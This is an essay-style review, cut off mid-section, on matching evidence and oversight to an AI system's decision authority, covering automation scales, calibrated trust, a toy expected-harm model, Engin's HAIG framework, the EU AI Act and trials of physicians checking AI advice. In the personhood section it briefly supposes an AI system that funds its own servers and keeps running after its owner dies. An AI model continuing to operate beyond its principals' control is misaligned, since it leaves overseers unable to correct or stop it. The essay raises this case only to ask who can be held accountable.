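# Matching trust requirements to decision authority in human-AI teams

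## Why the trust an AI system needs depends on what it may decide

In a human-AI team, a person and an AI system both contribute to a decision. The system may supply information, propose an answer, or act on its own. Before an organisation allows any of these, it has to decide how much evidence and supervision to require. Engineers, regulators and lawyers in several fields broadly agree that these requirements should increase with what the system may decide and with the damage a wrong decision would do.

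Suppose a program that looks for signs of a collapsed lung in chest X-rays is wrong on one image in a hundred, and three hospitals use it differently. The first shows its finding beside the patient's other results and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. In the second, the program proposes a diagnosis, which a doctor accepts or rejects. In the third, the program's finding is the diagnosis and no doctor looks at the image. Over 10,000 images, the program makes about 100 errors in each hospital. If doctors catch 90 of those errors in the first hospital and 50 in the second (invented figures), then 10 patients leave the first hospital with a wrong diagnosis, 50 leave the second and 100 leave the third, even though the program is equally accurate in all three.

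Medical regulators already tie the trust that software needs to what it may decide. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators draft shared guidance, treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. In earlier draft slides, IMDRF (2014) graded software by whether its output informs the management of a patient, drives it, or is the sole basis for diagnosis or treatment, and combined that grade with how serious the patient's situation is. An IMDRF consultation draft on clinical evaluation adds that evidence should be as rigorous as the software's risk and impact warrant.

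### Authority, autonomy and accountability

Decision authority is the right to turn a recommendation into a decision that takes effect. It can lie with the person, with the AI system, or with both under stated conditions. Process autonomy is how much of its work the system does without a person stepping in, whoever makes the final decision. The two are easy to confuse because they often rise together, but a system can have much of one and little of the other. A program that collects patient records overnight, ranks them by urgency and drafts a report on each has a lot of process autonomy, but it has no decision authority if a doctor must sign every report. A car park barrier that opens when a number plate matches a list does very little work, yet it alone determines who gets in.

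A person can also have formal authority over an AI system without being able to exercise it. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) discuss "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. It requires that people understand how a system reaches its decisions and can intervene effectively. For example, they write that if a doctor disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion, the doctor's correction has to take effect. They propose setting the AI system's authority according to risk. The system would decide routine matters such as data entry, propose decisions under human supervision in medium-risk work such as content moderation, and only support human decisions in high-risk uses such as surgical robots and weapons.

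Accountability concerns who must answer for the outcome, by explanation, sanction or compensation. Liu and Xu tie it closely to control. In their view, there is a basis for assigning responsibility when people can show that they met their reasonable duties of control at the critical stage, but not when they gave up control altogether. This is plausible for a supervisor sitting at a screen, but it fits less well where the law makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product regardless of who was in control when it failed. It is therefore safer to treat accountability separately from authority.

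Assurance is evidence, gathered by analysis, testing and monitoring, that a system performs its function acceptably. The word can also mean a feature of a system that raises or lowers a user's trust, which causes confusion. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, call these features "soft" assurances and distinguish them from "hard" assurances, which are structured evidence about whether a system meets its specification. A soft assurance, such as a confidence score on a display, may make a doctor more willing to accept a diagnosis whether or not the diagnosis is right, so it can't replace test results.

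A trust requirement is the evidence, oversight and accountability that must be in place before a system may hold a given authority. Oversight is what people do to monitor, correct, override or stop a system in use. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) gives an example for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking their own actions. In its framework, operators set approval thresholds, so that risky or low-confidence actions may need a person's explicit authorisation while lower-risk tasks run with less supervision. Operators may loosen the thresholds as the agent's validated record improves, but monitoring and audit stay in place.

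### Calibrated trust

Trust is a person's or institution's willingness to rely on a system in a given context. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the system that would justify relying on it. Much of the research on automation concerns cases where people trust a system more or less than those properties justify.

In the standard account, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to switch it on. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They call trust above that level overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it distrust, which leads to disuse.

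Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both caused harm. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene. They also cite pilots who failed to take manual control as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Disuse can also be a safety problem. Kraus et al. (2019) point out in *The more you know* that distrustful drivers keep control of the car even where the automation would drive more safely overall. A rule that only lowers trust will therefore do some harm.

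Lee and See add two refinements relevant to authority. "Resolution" is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability barely changes the user's trust. "Specificity" is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. A doctor who has found the X-ray program useful as a second opinion may still trust it when the hospital lets it discharge patients, although nobody has tested it in that role. Israelsen and Ahmed use "abuse" for a bad choice about where to deploy a system. This is usually a manager's mistake, and the user can't fix it by adjusting their trust.

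They also doubt that trust is the right thing to calibrate. In one experiment they describe, feedback on a system's performance raised the trust users reported, but the users' behaviour didn't match their reports. This is a reason for anyone setting a trust requirement to observe what reviewers do rather than ask them how they feel. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, cites conflicting results on whether calibrating trust improves performance, and accepts that calibration alone isn't enough for superior performance.

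### Older scales of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation that grade how work is divided between a person and a computer. In the version that later writers usually reproduce, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

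Some steps between levels change more than others. If a distracted supervisor doesn't respond, the computer does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. Moving from level 7 to level 8 changes only whether the computer reports automatically or on request.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single ladder of automation levels with four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One system can have a different level of automation in each stage. The X-ray program might collect and analyse images without help, suggest a diagnosis, and have no part in treatment. To choose the levels, they first consider the effects on human performance, then use the automation's reliability and the severity of its consequences as secondary criteria. Other frameworks on this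 subject tend to make severity one of the first criteria.

A coarser vocabulary, common in debates on autonomous weapons, has three positions. With a human in the loop, a person must initiate the action. A human on the loop can abort it, and a human out of the loop plays no part. These labels are easy to remember but leave out a great deal, including how much time the person has to decide. A doctor is in the loop whether she has twenty minutes per image or five seconds.

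Researchers have disagreed about whether level-of-automation scales are useful. According to the National Academies, critics object that the scales treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix the division of labour in advance. Defenders reply that a scale gives "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that levels can change during operation, and that designers have to choose some level anyway. The last point seems right. But the National Academies define the level of automation as the amount of control or authority granted to the system for a task, which combines authority and autonomy into one quantity.

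*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), written for teams that watch computer networks for attacks, defines human involvement as H = 1 − A, where A is the AI system's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this equation, a team cannot have both extensive automation and close human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects that trade-off. As *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) recounts, he puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both.

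Even two axes don't capture who is accountable for the result. Two hospitals might both run the X-ray program at level 6, so that its diagnosis stands unless a doctor vetoes it. In one, the doctor on duty is liable for a missed veto. In the other, the manufacturer has agreed to compensate patients for every wrong diagnosis. The two systems need different safeguards. The liable doctor needs time, information and a working veto, while the manufacturer needs records of what went wrong and the power to withdraw the software. The Human-AI Governance (HAIG) framework addresses this by making accountability a separate dimension, alongside decision authority and process autonomy.

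Naming a responsible party may not always be enough. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that provide and deploy AI systems, and assumes that they can bear meaningful responsibility. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) finds that this assumption holds for low- and moderate-risk systems, which typically don't involve feedback loops between people and machines. It may fail only when such loops connect human decision-makers with groups of agents and the combined autonomy exceeds a set threshold. Systems without loops remain governable however autonomous they are.

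### A simple model of expected harm

A little arithmetic connects authority, review and evidence. The model here is an illustration, and no regulator's formula. Let p be the AI system's error rate, d the detection share (the fraction of its errors that human reviewers catch and correct) and L the loss from each uncorrected error. A fraction p of decisions are wrong, and a fraction 1 − d of those get past review, so

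expected harm per decision = p(1 − d)L.

If an institution will tolerate an expected harm of at most H per decision, the error rate must satisfy

p ≤ H / ((1 − d)L).

Set L at 10,000 and H at 10, in any unit of loss. The three hospitals then come out as follows.

| Role of the program | Detection share | Highest permitted error rate | Expected harm at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | 90% | 1% | 10 |
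| Recommends | 50% | 0.2% | 50 |
| Decides, with no review | 0% | 0.1% | 100 |

The program's 1% error rate is just low enough for the first role. The rate would have to be a fifth of that for the second role and a tenth for the third. The permitted rates fall in proportion as the loss rises. If L were 100,000, they would be 0.1%, 0.02% and 0.01%.

The answer depends heavily on d. An institution that assumes its reviewers catch 90% of errors when they catch only 50% will accept an error rate five times too high, so experiments that measure detection shares are very important to this approach. The detection share also changes as the system improves. The National Academies describe an "automation conundrum", in which people overseeing more reliable automation become less likely to notice critical information and take over when needed. Suppose engineers halve the program's error rate from 1%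 to 0.5%, but the doctors, seeing fewer mistakes, relax and catch only half of them. Expected harm then rises from 10 to 25.

The model also leaves out cases where doctors overrule a correct diagnosis. Because of these errors, reviewing a very accurate system can make results worse, even when the reviewer is good at spotting mistakes. If doctors overrule a fraction f of correct outputs, each at the same loss L, review adds (1 − p)fL to the expected harm. It then helps only if pd is greater than (1 − p)f. For a program with a 0.1% error rate and doctors who catch 90% of its errors, review does more harm than good if the doctors overrule more than about one correct output in 1,100.

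Expected harm is an average, so it also hides rare catastrophes. An error that occurs once in a million decisions and causes 10 million units of harm adds 10 to the expected harm per decision, the same as an error that occurs once in a thousand and causes 10,000. Testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above one in a thousand, and about 3 million to rule out a rate above one in a million. Human review helps less here than the formula suggests. The National Academies note that people are most likely to miss rare and unexpected events, so the detection share may be lowest where the loss is greatest.

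The model fails in two ways when errors are correlated. First, a faulty software update can cause the same wrong diagnosis in thousands of patients in one morning, and the expected harm per decision does not indicate whether a hospital could cope with them all at once. Second, people and machines can fail on the same cases. The National Academies cite work showing that calibrated trust makes no difference when a person's performance closely tracks the machine's, because there is little to gain from knowing when to defer. The same problem affects extra reviewers. Two doctors who each catch 90% of errors catch 99% between them if their misses are independent, which would raise the permitted error rate in the example from 1% to 10%. If both doctors miss the same faint shadows, the second adds nothing and the limit stays at 1%.

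## The Human-AI Governance framework: three scales and seven thresholds

The Human-AI Governance (HAIG) framework is a method for describing how people and an AI system share a decision and working out what evidence and supervision that arrangement needs. Zeynep Engin's *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (2025, last revised March 2026) places a system on three continuous scales and marks seven thresholds along them. At each threshold, one kind of evidence is no longer enough and another has to take over.

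The case for keeping the scales separate draws on a shorter paper, *Toward Adaptive Categories*, in which Engin and Hand (2025) argue that fixed labels such as "high-risk" or "human in the loop" no longer suffice for AI systems whose role changes after they go into use. In one of their examples, lenders introduced credit-scoring programs to support decisions, but reviewers deferred to the scores more and more, until the programs were in effect making the decisions.

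### The three scales

At the human-led end of the decision authority scale, a system informs and a person decides, as is usual in medical diagnosis. People and software often share authority over which content a website shows. In automated trading, the software may have nearly all the authority. Engin adds the idea of "reasoning authority", which is how far people accept a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. A doctor who copies the X-ray program's explanation into a patient's notes has given it some reasoning authority, even if the doctor still makes the diagnosis.

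The scale of process autonomy runs from systems that need a clinician to enter every parameter, through patient monitors that collect data by themselves once a person has switched them on, to platforms at the AI-led end that change how often they collect data as the patient's condition changes. Supervision has to change too, from watching the system work near the human-led end to setting limits in advance near the AI-led end, where supervisors step in when the system approaches a limit or meets a case unlike those it was validated on.

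Accountability configuration is how an arrangement divides responsibility for outcomes. With a simple diagnostic tool, the clinician is responsible for nearly everything. With a more advanced tool, the hospital becomes responsible for validating it, while the clinician remains responsible for the decision. At the far end of the scale, developers, hospitals, regulators and clinicians share responsibility.

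Engin chose these scales because any arrangement has to settle three separate questions: who decides, how much human involvement the work requires, and who answers for the result. Engin treats transparency, explainability, fairness and the right to contest a decision as conditions that affect where a system should sit on the scales, rather than as scales themselves. In Engin's view, the main danger is a mismatch between the scales, as when a system runs with a lot of autonomy without being authorized to decide, or appears to have authority while nobody is responsible for what it does. Describing a system by a single level of automation would hide both problems.

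Two sectors in Engin's comparison combine the scales in opposite ways. In financial technology, software runs the process and people make the decisions. Regulators delegate routine decisions to AI but keep tight control over how it reaches them. Engin calls both strategies valid. Engin and Hand show why the combination matters with a fraud detection algorithm that runs without supervision. Modest safeguards may do if it only flags suspicious payments for a person to review, since a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. It needs stronger safeguards if it declines payments automatically, because a false alarm then leaves a customer unable to pay. The sector comparison is only an illustration, as Engin didn't measure where banks or regulators sit on the scales, and individual firms surely differ.

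Systems can also move in either direction along the scales. Several large platforms let AI take over most content moderation, then brought back stronger human oversight after wrongly removed posts had damaged users' trust. Engin sees this as governance working properly, although it would be a step backwards under a framework that treated autonomy as the natural next stage.

### The four primary thresholds

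Engin calls the first threshold "verification to delegation." People cross it when they stop checking every output and instead check a sample, relying on statistics for the rest, usually because the system produces too many decisions to review. Engin's example is a tax administration that moves from reviewing all of its algorithm's determinations to auditing some of them. It then needs a valid sampling method, a performance benchmark that justifies partial checking, triggers that send unusual cases to full review, and a sampling rate that it adjusts as results come in. The threshold's position varies by field. Healthcare keeps full checking longer than finance because it tolerates less risk.

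Moving from full review to sampling requires a much more accurate algorithm, because a sample mostly just counts errors that full review would correct. In the simple model of expected harm, an algorithm could be wrong 1% of the time if officials reviewed every case and caught 90% of the errors. If they check only 2% of cases with the same skill, they catch 1.8% of all errors, and the permitted error rate falls to about 0.1%. The algorithm must therefore make about a tenth as many errors as soon as the tax administration stops reviewing most of its output. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, officials would have to examine about 3,300 cases and find no errors, which is a 2% sample of 165,000 determinations. These numbers are invented, since Engin gives no sampling or error rates.

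At the process-to-outcome threshold, people can no longer justify relying on a system by understanding how it works, so they need evidence about its results instead. Engin's example is software that advises judges. A court can inspect a set of written rules line by line, but it can't fully explain a complex statistical model. Engin lists validation against outcomes, tests of how the output changes when the facts of a case change, audits for bias, and other forms of transparency to compensate for the missing explanation. Validation against outcomes works for sepsis prediction, where a hospital soon learns which patients became ill. It works less well in court because, if a judge keeps a defendant in custody on the software's advice, nobody finds out whether that person would have offended if released. The record of outcomes is therefore missing the cases where the advice had the most effect.

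The information-to-authority threshold separates systems that inform people from systems that decide within a defined area. In healthcare, a program may first supply facts, then recommend, and finally decide certain standardised cases alone. Engin's example of authority granted gradually is automated screening for diabetic eye disease. Before the threshold, the user's judgement is a safeguard, so evidence that the information is accurate may be enough. After it, the organisation needs clear limits on what the system may decide, a reliable way to detect cases outside those limits, regular audits of automated decisions and a working procedure for human intervention. Engin combines two steps in this threshold, from information to recommendation and from recommendation to authority. That is a drawback, because only the second step removes the last person who could stop an error.

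Engin's fourth primary threshold, individual to collective, applies when several AI systems begin to affect one another. In a city where separate systems manage traffic, energy and emergency services, each system may pass its own tests and still contribute to a failure. For example, the traffic system might close a road to save energy just as the dispatch system sends an ambulance down it. The city therefore also needs to test the systems together, monitor their interactions, and agree on who is responsible for outcomes that no single system produced.

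### The three secondary thresholds

The direct-to-indirect supervision threshold concerns systems already in operation. Modern intensive care monitors have crossed it. A nurse doesn't watch every reading, so the hospital relies on defined operating limits, alerts when a patient or the system approaches one, periodic reviews and a way for staff to take over. This threshold is similar to the verification-to-delegation threshold, and a system may well cross both at once. But delegation concerns checking the system's outputs, while supervision concerns control of the system as it runs.

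At the institutional-to-public threshold, it is no longer enough for the organisation using a system to have confidence in it. Engin's example is welfare software that moves from the back office to handling citizens' applications. The agency can cross this threshold without changing the software. Technical validation may have satisfied the agency, but applicants need an explanation they can follow and a way to appeal.

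A system crosses from operational to strategic when its routine decisions add up to a policy. Predictive policing software may start by suggesting where to send patrols on a given night. After a few years, these suggestions may have shaped which crimes and neighbourhoods a police force treats as priorities. Measures of how well the software performs each task would not reveal this. Engin calls for regular assessment of its effects on policy and for democratic oversight of the resulting strategy.

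The thresholds are spread unevenly across the three scales, and none belongs to accountability alone. "Information to authority" belongs to decision authority, and Engin links "verification to delegation" and "direct to indirect supervision" mainly to process autonomy. "Institutional to public" and "operational to strategic" partly concern accountability, and "individual to collective" involves all three scales. The lack of a threshold specific to accountability is a weakness, since a separate accountability scale is much of what distinguishes HAIG from older scales of automation. A hospital that transfers liability for missed diagnoses from its doctors to a manufacturer may cross no threshold, even though it has greatly changed who is accountable.

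### An emergency dispatch system

Engin and Hand sketch how an AI system for dispatching emergency services might move along the scales. When a city first introduces it, people make most decisions and accountability is clear. As the city relies on it more, the system acts with more autonomy in real time, and responsibility spreads across dispatchers, developers and city managers. The system crosses thresholds during this shift but keeps the same label.

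Their sketch has no numbers, so here is a hypothetical example. Suppose the system recommends which ambulance to send, a dispatcher needs two minutes to check a recommendation, and five dispatchers are free to check. Together they can check 150 recommendations an hour. At 100 calls an hour, they can check everything. At 300, either half of the recommendations go unchecked or each gets half the attention. The control room reaches the verification-to-delegation threshold at around 150 calls an hour, whether or not anyone has announced a change of policy.

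The city now has to choose which calls people will check. It could have a dispatcher check every call where the address is uncertain or the caller reports that someone isn't breathing. It should also have some calls checked at random, because the error rate among difficult calls is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest.

Suppose the city then allows the system to send ambulances without confirmation during busy hours. The system would cross the information-to-authority threshold when those hours begin and cross back when calls subside. If it sends the wrong ambulance at a busy hour and a patient dies, an inquiry would have to consider a dispatcher who never saw the recommendation, developers who chose how the system ranks ambulances, and managers who decided when it could act alone. The inquiry would be easier if the city had settled each party's responsibility before the new rule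 took effect. Under HAIG, the city would do this when it changes the rule. A category such as "dispatch software with human oversight" could cover the system both before and after the change.

### Radiology

Engin's main case study is healthcare, and its clearest example is radiology. Early programs for reading medical images matched patterns according to written rules. The neural networks that replaced them had to be validated statistically because nobody could check their reasoning step by step. More recent systems build on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. These systems may develop abilities their designers didn't plan, such as recognising a second disease. The purpose has been diagnosis throughout, so Engin concludes that a category based on purpose alone would miss changes in the evidence required.

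The conclusion is sound, but much of the change in this history comes from technology rather than a shift along the three scales. A neural network that only shows its finding to a doctor has no decision authority, yet it is just as opaque as one that diagnoses alone. To account for this, Engin describes four typical configurations of technology, from rule-based systems to networks of agents, each with its own conditions for trustworthiness. Engin usefully warns that institutions may skip a configuration or adopt them out of order, and that their experience with older tools can then mislead them. A reader who knows a system's position on all three scales therefore still can't tell whether its workings can be explained, and so whether it has crossed the process-to-outcome threshold.

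In healthcare, authority has also sometimes moved back towards people. Engin reports that some medication systems gained authority and then lost it after they met unexpected cases, and that hospitals often scaled back automated sepsis alerts because staff were getting too many. These examples support the claim that organisations adjust authority by trial and error, but they don't show that anyone used thresholds like Engin's, or that doing so would have avoided the errors.

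### The EU AI Act's risk tiers

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk tiers, mainly by their purpose and potential harm. Engin places each tier on the HAIG scales to show how much systems in the same tier can differ.

| Risk tier | Usual position | Differences within the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (prohibited) | Past information to authority and past direct supervision, with responsibility obscured | Subliminal manipulation has extreme authority and moderate autonomy; a citizen-scoring system may leave the consequences to people but gather its data unaided |
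| High | Around verification to delegation, often near process to outcome, usually short of information to authority | Diagnostic software has a lot of autonomy while doctors decide; recruitment software has some authority to screen candidates but less autonomy |
| Limited | Short of information to authority, sometimes past direct supervision | A chatbot runs a conversation with a lot of autonomy but decides little of consequence |
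| Minimal | Below the main thresholds | A video game's AI adapts play freely but has no authority outside the game |

Engin proposes using these differences to tailor the Act's duties to each system. For instance, human oversight would differ between a system near the verification-to-delegation threshold and one near the process-to-outcome threshold. A system with a lot of process autonomy would need closer monitoring while it runs.

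The positions are Engin's own judgements of typical systems, and some of them suggest that the scales omit the main basis for the tiers. In one example, a citizen-scoring system assigns scores while people determine the consequences. This system is nearer to the human-led end than many permitted systems, but it is in the prohibited tier because of the harm it does to people, and HAIG has no scale for harm. Engin does say that fields tolerate different amounts of risk and so place their thresholds differently, but treats severity as background rather than measuring it. In the model of expected harm, HAIG helps to estimate the detection share, because authority and autonomy affect who is in a position to catch an error, but it gives no value for the loss.

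### Scales and fixed categories

That gap is a good reason to use scales and categories together, as Engin recommends. An organisation would first find its system's risk category, which sets the minimum legal duties. It would then use the scales to choose oversight suited to the system within that category. Regulators would keep the categories and write guidance for variations within them.

The argument for scales is strongest when one product has several uses or changes over time. Engin and Hand point out that the same language model can summarise articles and support clinical decisions. They also describe a recommendation algorithm that a regulator rates as low-risk. Its behaviour becomes riskier as its training data changes, but it never crosses a boundary that would prompt anyone to review it again.

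The main argument for categories is certainty. A company needs to know its duties before launch, and a court needs to be able to say afterwards whether the company met them. If the duties depended on a position that shifts with use, a company might break the law without having done anything new. Engin and Hand accept part of this argument and compare the problem to a trade-off in statistics, where a model that is too rigid misses real patterns and one that is too flexible reacts to noise. Because categories that change constantly would be as bad as categories that never change, Engin and Hand want cut-offs that move deliberately, in response to substantial changes.

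They reply that many good categories are already cut-offs on a scale. Doctors calculate body mass index from height and weight, and call people overweight above 25 and obese above 30. Lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale, then raise or lower the score they require as the economy changes. Hand's earlier work on credit scoring showed that lenders can even adjust the definition of a "good" customer to get better predictions.

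These comparisons show that scales and categories are compatible, but also that HAIG lacks an agreed way to measure a system's position. Anyone who measures a person's height and weight can calculate the same body mass index. A lender can compare its scores with the loans that borrowers repaid. Two auditors placing the same dispatch system on the accountability scale would have no agreed procedure to follow, and no later event would show which of them was right. HAIG can supplement the AI Act without such a procedure, since a rough placement may still reveal a mismatch. Engin also suggests that some countries could base their regulation on HAIG instead of fixed tiers. The lack of a measure would then be a much more serious problem, because a regulator can't enforce a requirement that depends on a position nobody can establish.

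### Whether the scales are independent

Engin describes the three scales (authority, autonomy and accountability) as "theoretically orthogonal", meaning that a system's position on one does not restrict its position on the others. Engin accepts that they often move together in practice, and treats this as a warning sign. If all three shift at once, an organisation may not notice that it examined only one.

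Two correlated measures can both be useful, as height and weight are to doctors. Separate scales are justified if real systems score high on one and low on the other, and need different safeguards when they do. The fraud detection algorithm meets both conditions, so decision authority and process autonomy seem worth separating.

A more serious problem is that a change on one scale can cause a change on another. Engin and Hand describe clinical software that starts as an adviser. Clinicians come to trust it and rarely overrule it, so it gains authority in practice that nobody granted, and the accountability rules written for an adviser no longer fit. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a framework for judging whether an authority far more capable than people could be legitimate, calls its dimensions "analytically distinct but not independent". That description fits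 HAIG's scales better than "orthogonal" does. Engin's diagram also places all the thresholds on a single line from human-dominant to AI-dominant, which leaves no place for a system that is far along one scale and not another. The curve of "trust complexity" that rises steeply along this line is an illustration, not based on data.

There is also a formal argument against independence. The theorem in *The Accountability Horizon*, on feedback loops between people and AI agents, sets four conditions for assigning responsibility to individuals:

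- Anyone held responsible must have helped to cause the outcome.
- Nobody's responsibility may exceed what they could foresee.
- For every kind of outcome, at least one party must bear a substantial share.
- The shares must add up to the whole.

If the smallest loop containing both people and AI has n members, the conditions cannot all be met once every AI agent's autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n. Autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how often the agent acts outside human approval and one for how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.8 and 0.7 has an autonomy of 0.56. This exceeds the limit of 0.5 for a loop of the agent and one doctor, but not the limit of about 0.67 for a loop of three.

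If the theorem's assumptions hold, an organisation that chooses a lot of autonomy in a tight loop has fewer choices about accountability, so the scales are independent only over part of their range. But the result depends on dividing responsibility among individuals. It no longer holds if a group can be responsible as a whole, and Engin expects shared responsibility at the far end of the accountability scale. The tests used 3,000 randomly generated groups, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how many real teams exceed the limit.

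Other authors have chosen different scales. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, also uses three dimensions that it calls independent: the authority people delegate to a system, how long its goals and permissions persist, and how directly its actions affect the world. The last ranges from software replicas to live services and physical machinery, and it comes closer to severity than anything in HAIG. Engin's three questions are reasonable for any arrangement, but how much damage the arrangement could do is at least as basic a question.

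### Whether an AI system can be accountable

All three HAIG scales run from human-dominant to AI-dominant. This is easy to understand for authority and autonomy, but it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to be accountable.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses a definition common in political science. An agent is accountable to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a manager, if the forum can demand information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction. Too much of today's AI meets none of these three conditions. As a remedy, Kun proposes a mechanism in which the forum questions a responsible party, such as the developer, and the consequences lead to changes in the AI.

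Rules for AI agents generally also hold people or organisations accountable. Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for agents keeps people accountable for the risks, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes five autonomy levels, and even at the highest, the organisation that delegated the authority remains accountable.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law solved a similar problem with ships, whose owners were often abroad or hidden behind other companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim, which doesn't require the ship to be conscious. Leibo and colleagues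 suggest that courts could also seize an AI system's funds or halt its software.

This would work for compensation, as long as the system has money, but it is less convincing as a sanction. Arresting a ship puts pressure on its owners, who can come to court to get it back. An AI system without an owner has nobody to pressure in this way, and software, unlike a ship, can be in several places at once. AI may have a more modest role in accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats learning and better future behaviour as the broader purpose of accountability, beyond sanctions and blame. On that view, an agent could usefully answer questions about what it did while a company remained liable for it.

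Engin's own examples don't require an accountable machine either. At the AI-led end in healthcare, developers, institutions, regulators and clinicians share responsibility. The scale therefore seems to run from concentrated to dispersed responsibility, and "AI-dominant" is a misleading name for the far end. An organisation also doesn't have to accept dispersed responsibility just because its system has become more capable. For example, a manufacturer that takes on all liability for an autonomous product puts a very independent system at the concentrated end.

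Some functions may have to stay with people on all three scales. In a companion paper, *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), Engin and Hand argue that democratic legitimacy requires certain governance functions to remain under human authority, however capable AI becomes. No amount of evidence about AI performance would meet the trust requirement for these functions.

### Whether the thresholds can be tested

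HAIG is a conceptual framework. Engin says its main limitation is the lack of evidence from tracking organisations over time, and lists measuring the scales as future work. Engin answers critics who want more than principles by saying that the thresholds are propositions researchers can test. They imply that governance will run into trouble at particular points, which studies could disprove.

As they stand, the thresholds are hard to prove wrong. Engin defines a threshold as a point where existing governance mechanisms become insufficient, so the framework fits whether an agency's safeguards fail or hold. Engin also says the position of each threshold depends partly on the attitudes of professionals, institutions and the public, so a defender of the framework could attribute an unexpected result to those attitudes.

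A proper test would require locating the threshold before anything goes wrong. The control room example suggests that this is possible for the threshold between verification and delegation, because workload and checking time are both measurable. Researchers could then test the prediction that, once past that point, control rooms that still claim to check everything will let more errors through than those that have switched to sampling with triggers for difficult calls. Utah's staged grant of authority over prescription renewals is a real example of a move from verification to delegation.

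The threshold from information to authority is harder to locate, because a system can gain authority without any formal decision. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals track how often clinicians override a diagnostic system. This rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If the X-ray program makes 10 errors in 1,000 images, a doctor who catches 90% of them and never overrules a correct diagnosis will override it 9 times, and one who catches half will override it 5 times. Chance alone could produce that difference. If engineers improve the program, overrides will fall even if the doctors are as careful as before. To find out whether doctors are still exercising judgement, a hospital would have to show them cases where it knows the program is wrong and count how many they catch.

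## Experiments on how well people check AI decisions

Most frameworks set lower trust requirements for an AI system when a person makes the final decision, and researchers have tested whether people catch enough errors to justify this. In the model of expected harm, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors raises the permitted error rate to ten times the rate without review, but one who catches 30% raises it to only about 1.4 times that rate.

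Older research rarely measured what share of an AI system's mistakes a reviewer would catch. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people made decisions rather than created content. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert, though in one experiment they followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype. Neither study measures the share of mistakes caught, since the first compares overall scores and the second compares two sources of advice. Some later trials plant errors or record each decision in enough detail to identify the AI's mistakes.

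### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group given errors and 90.5% in the other group.

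The trial shows that wrong advice did harm, but it doesn't show how often physicians caught the errors, because the scores combine flawed cases with sound ones. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the physicians given bad advice still reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases. But only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of those correct diagnoses probably came from physicians who never saw the error.

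In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded enough data to calculate a detection share. They tested CORA, a program that uses a language model to answer dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, and kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

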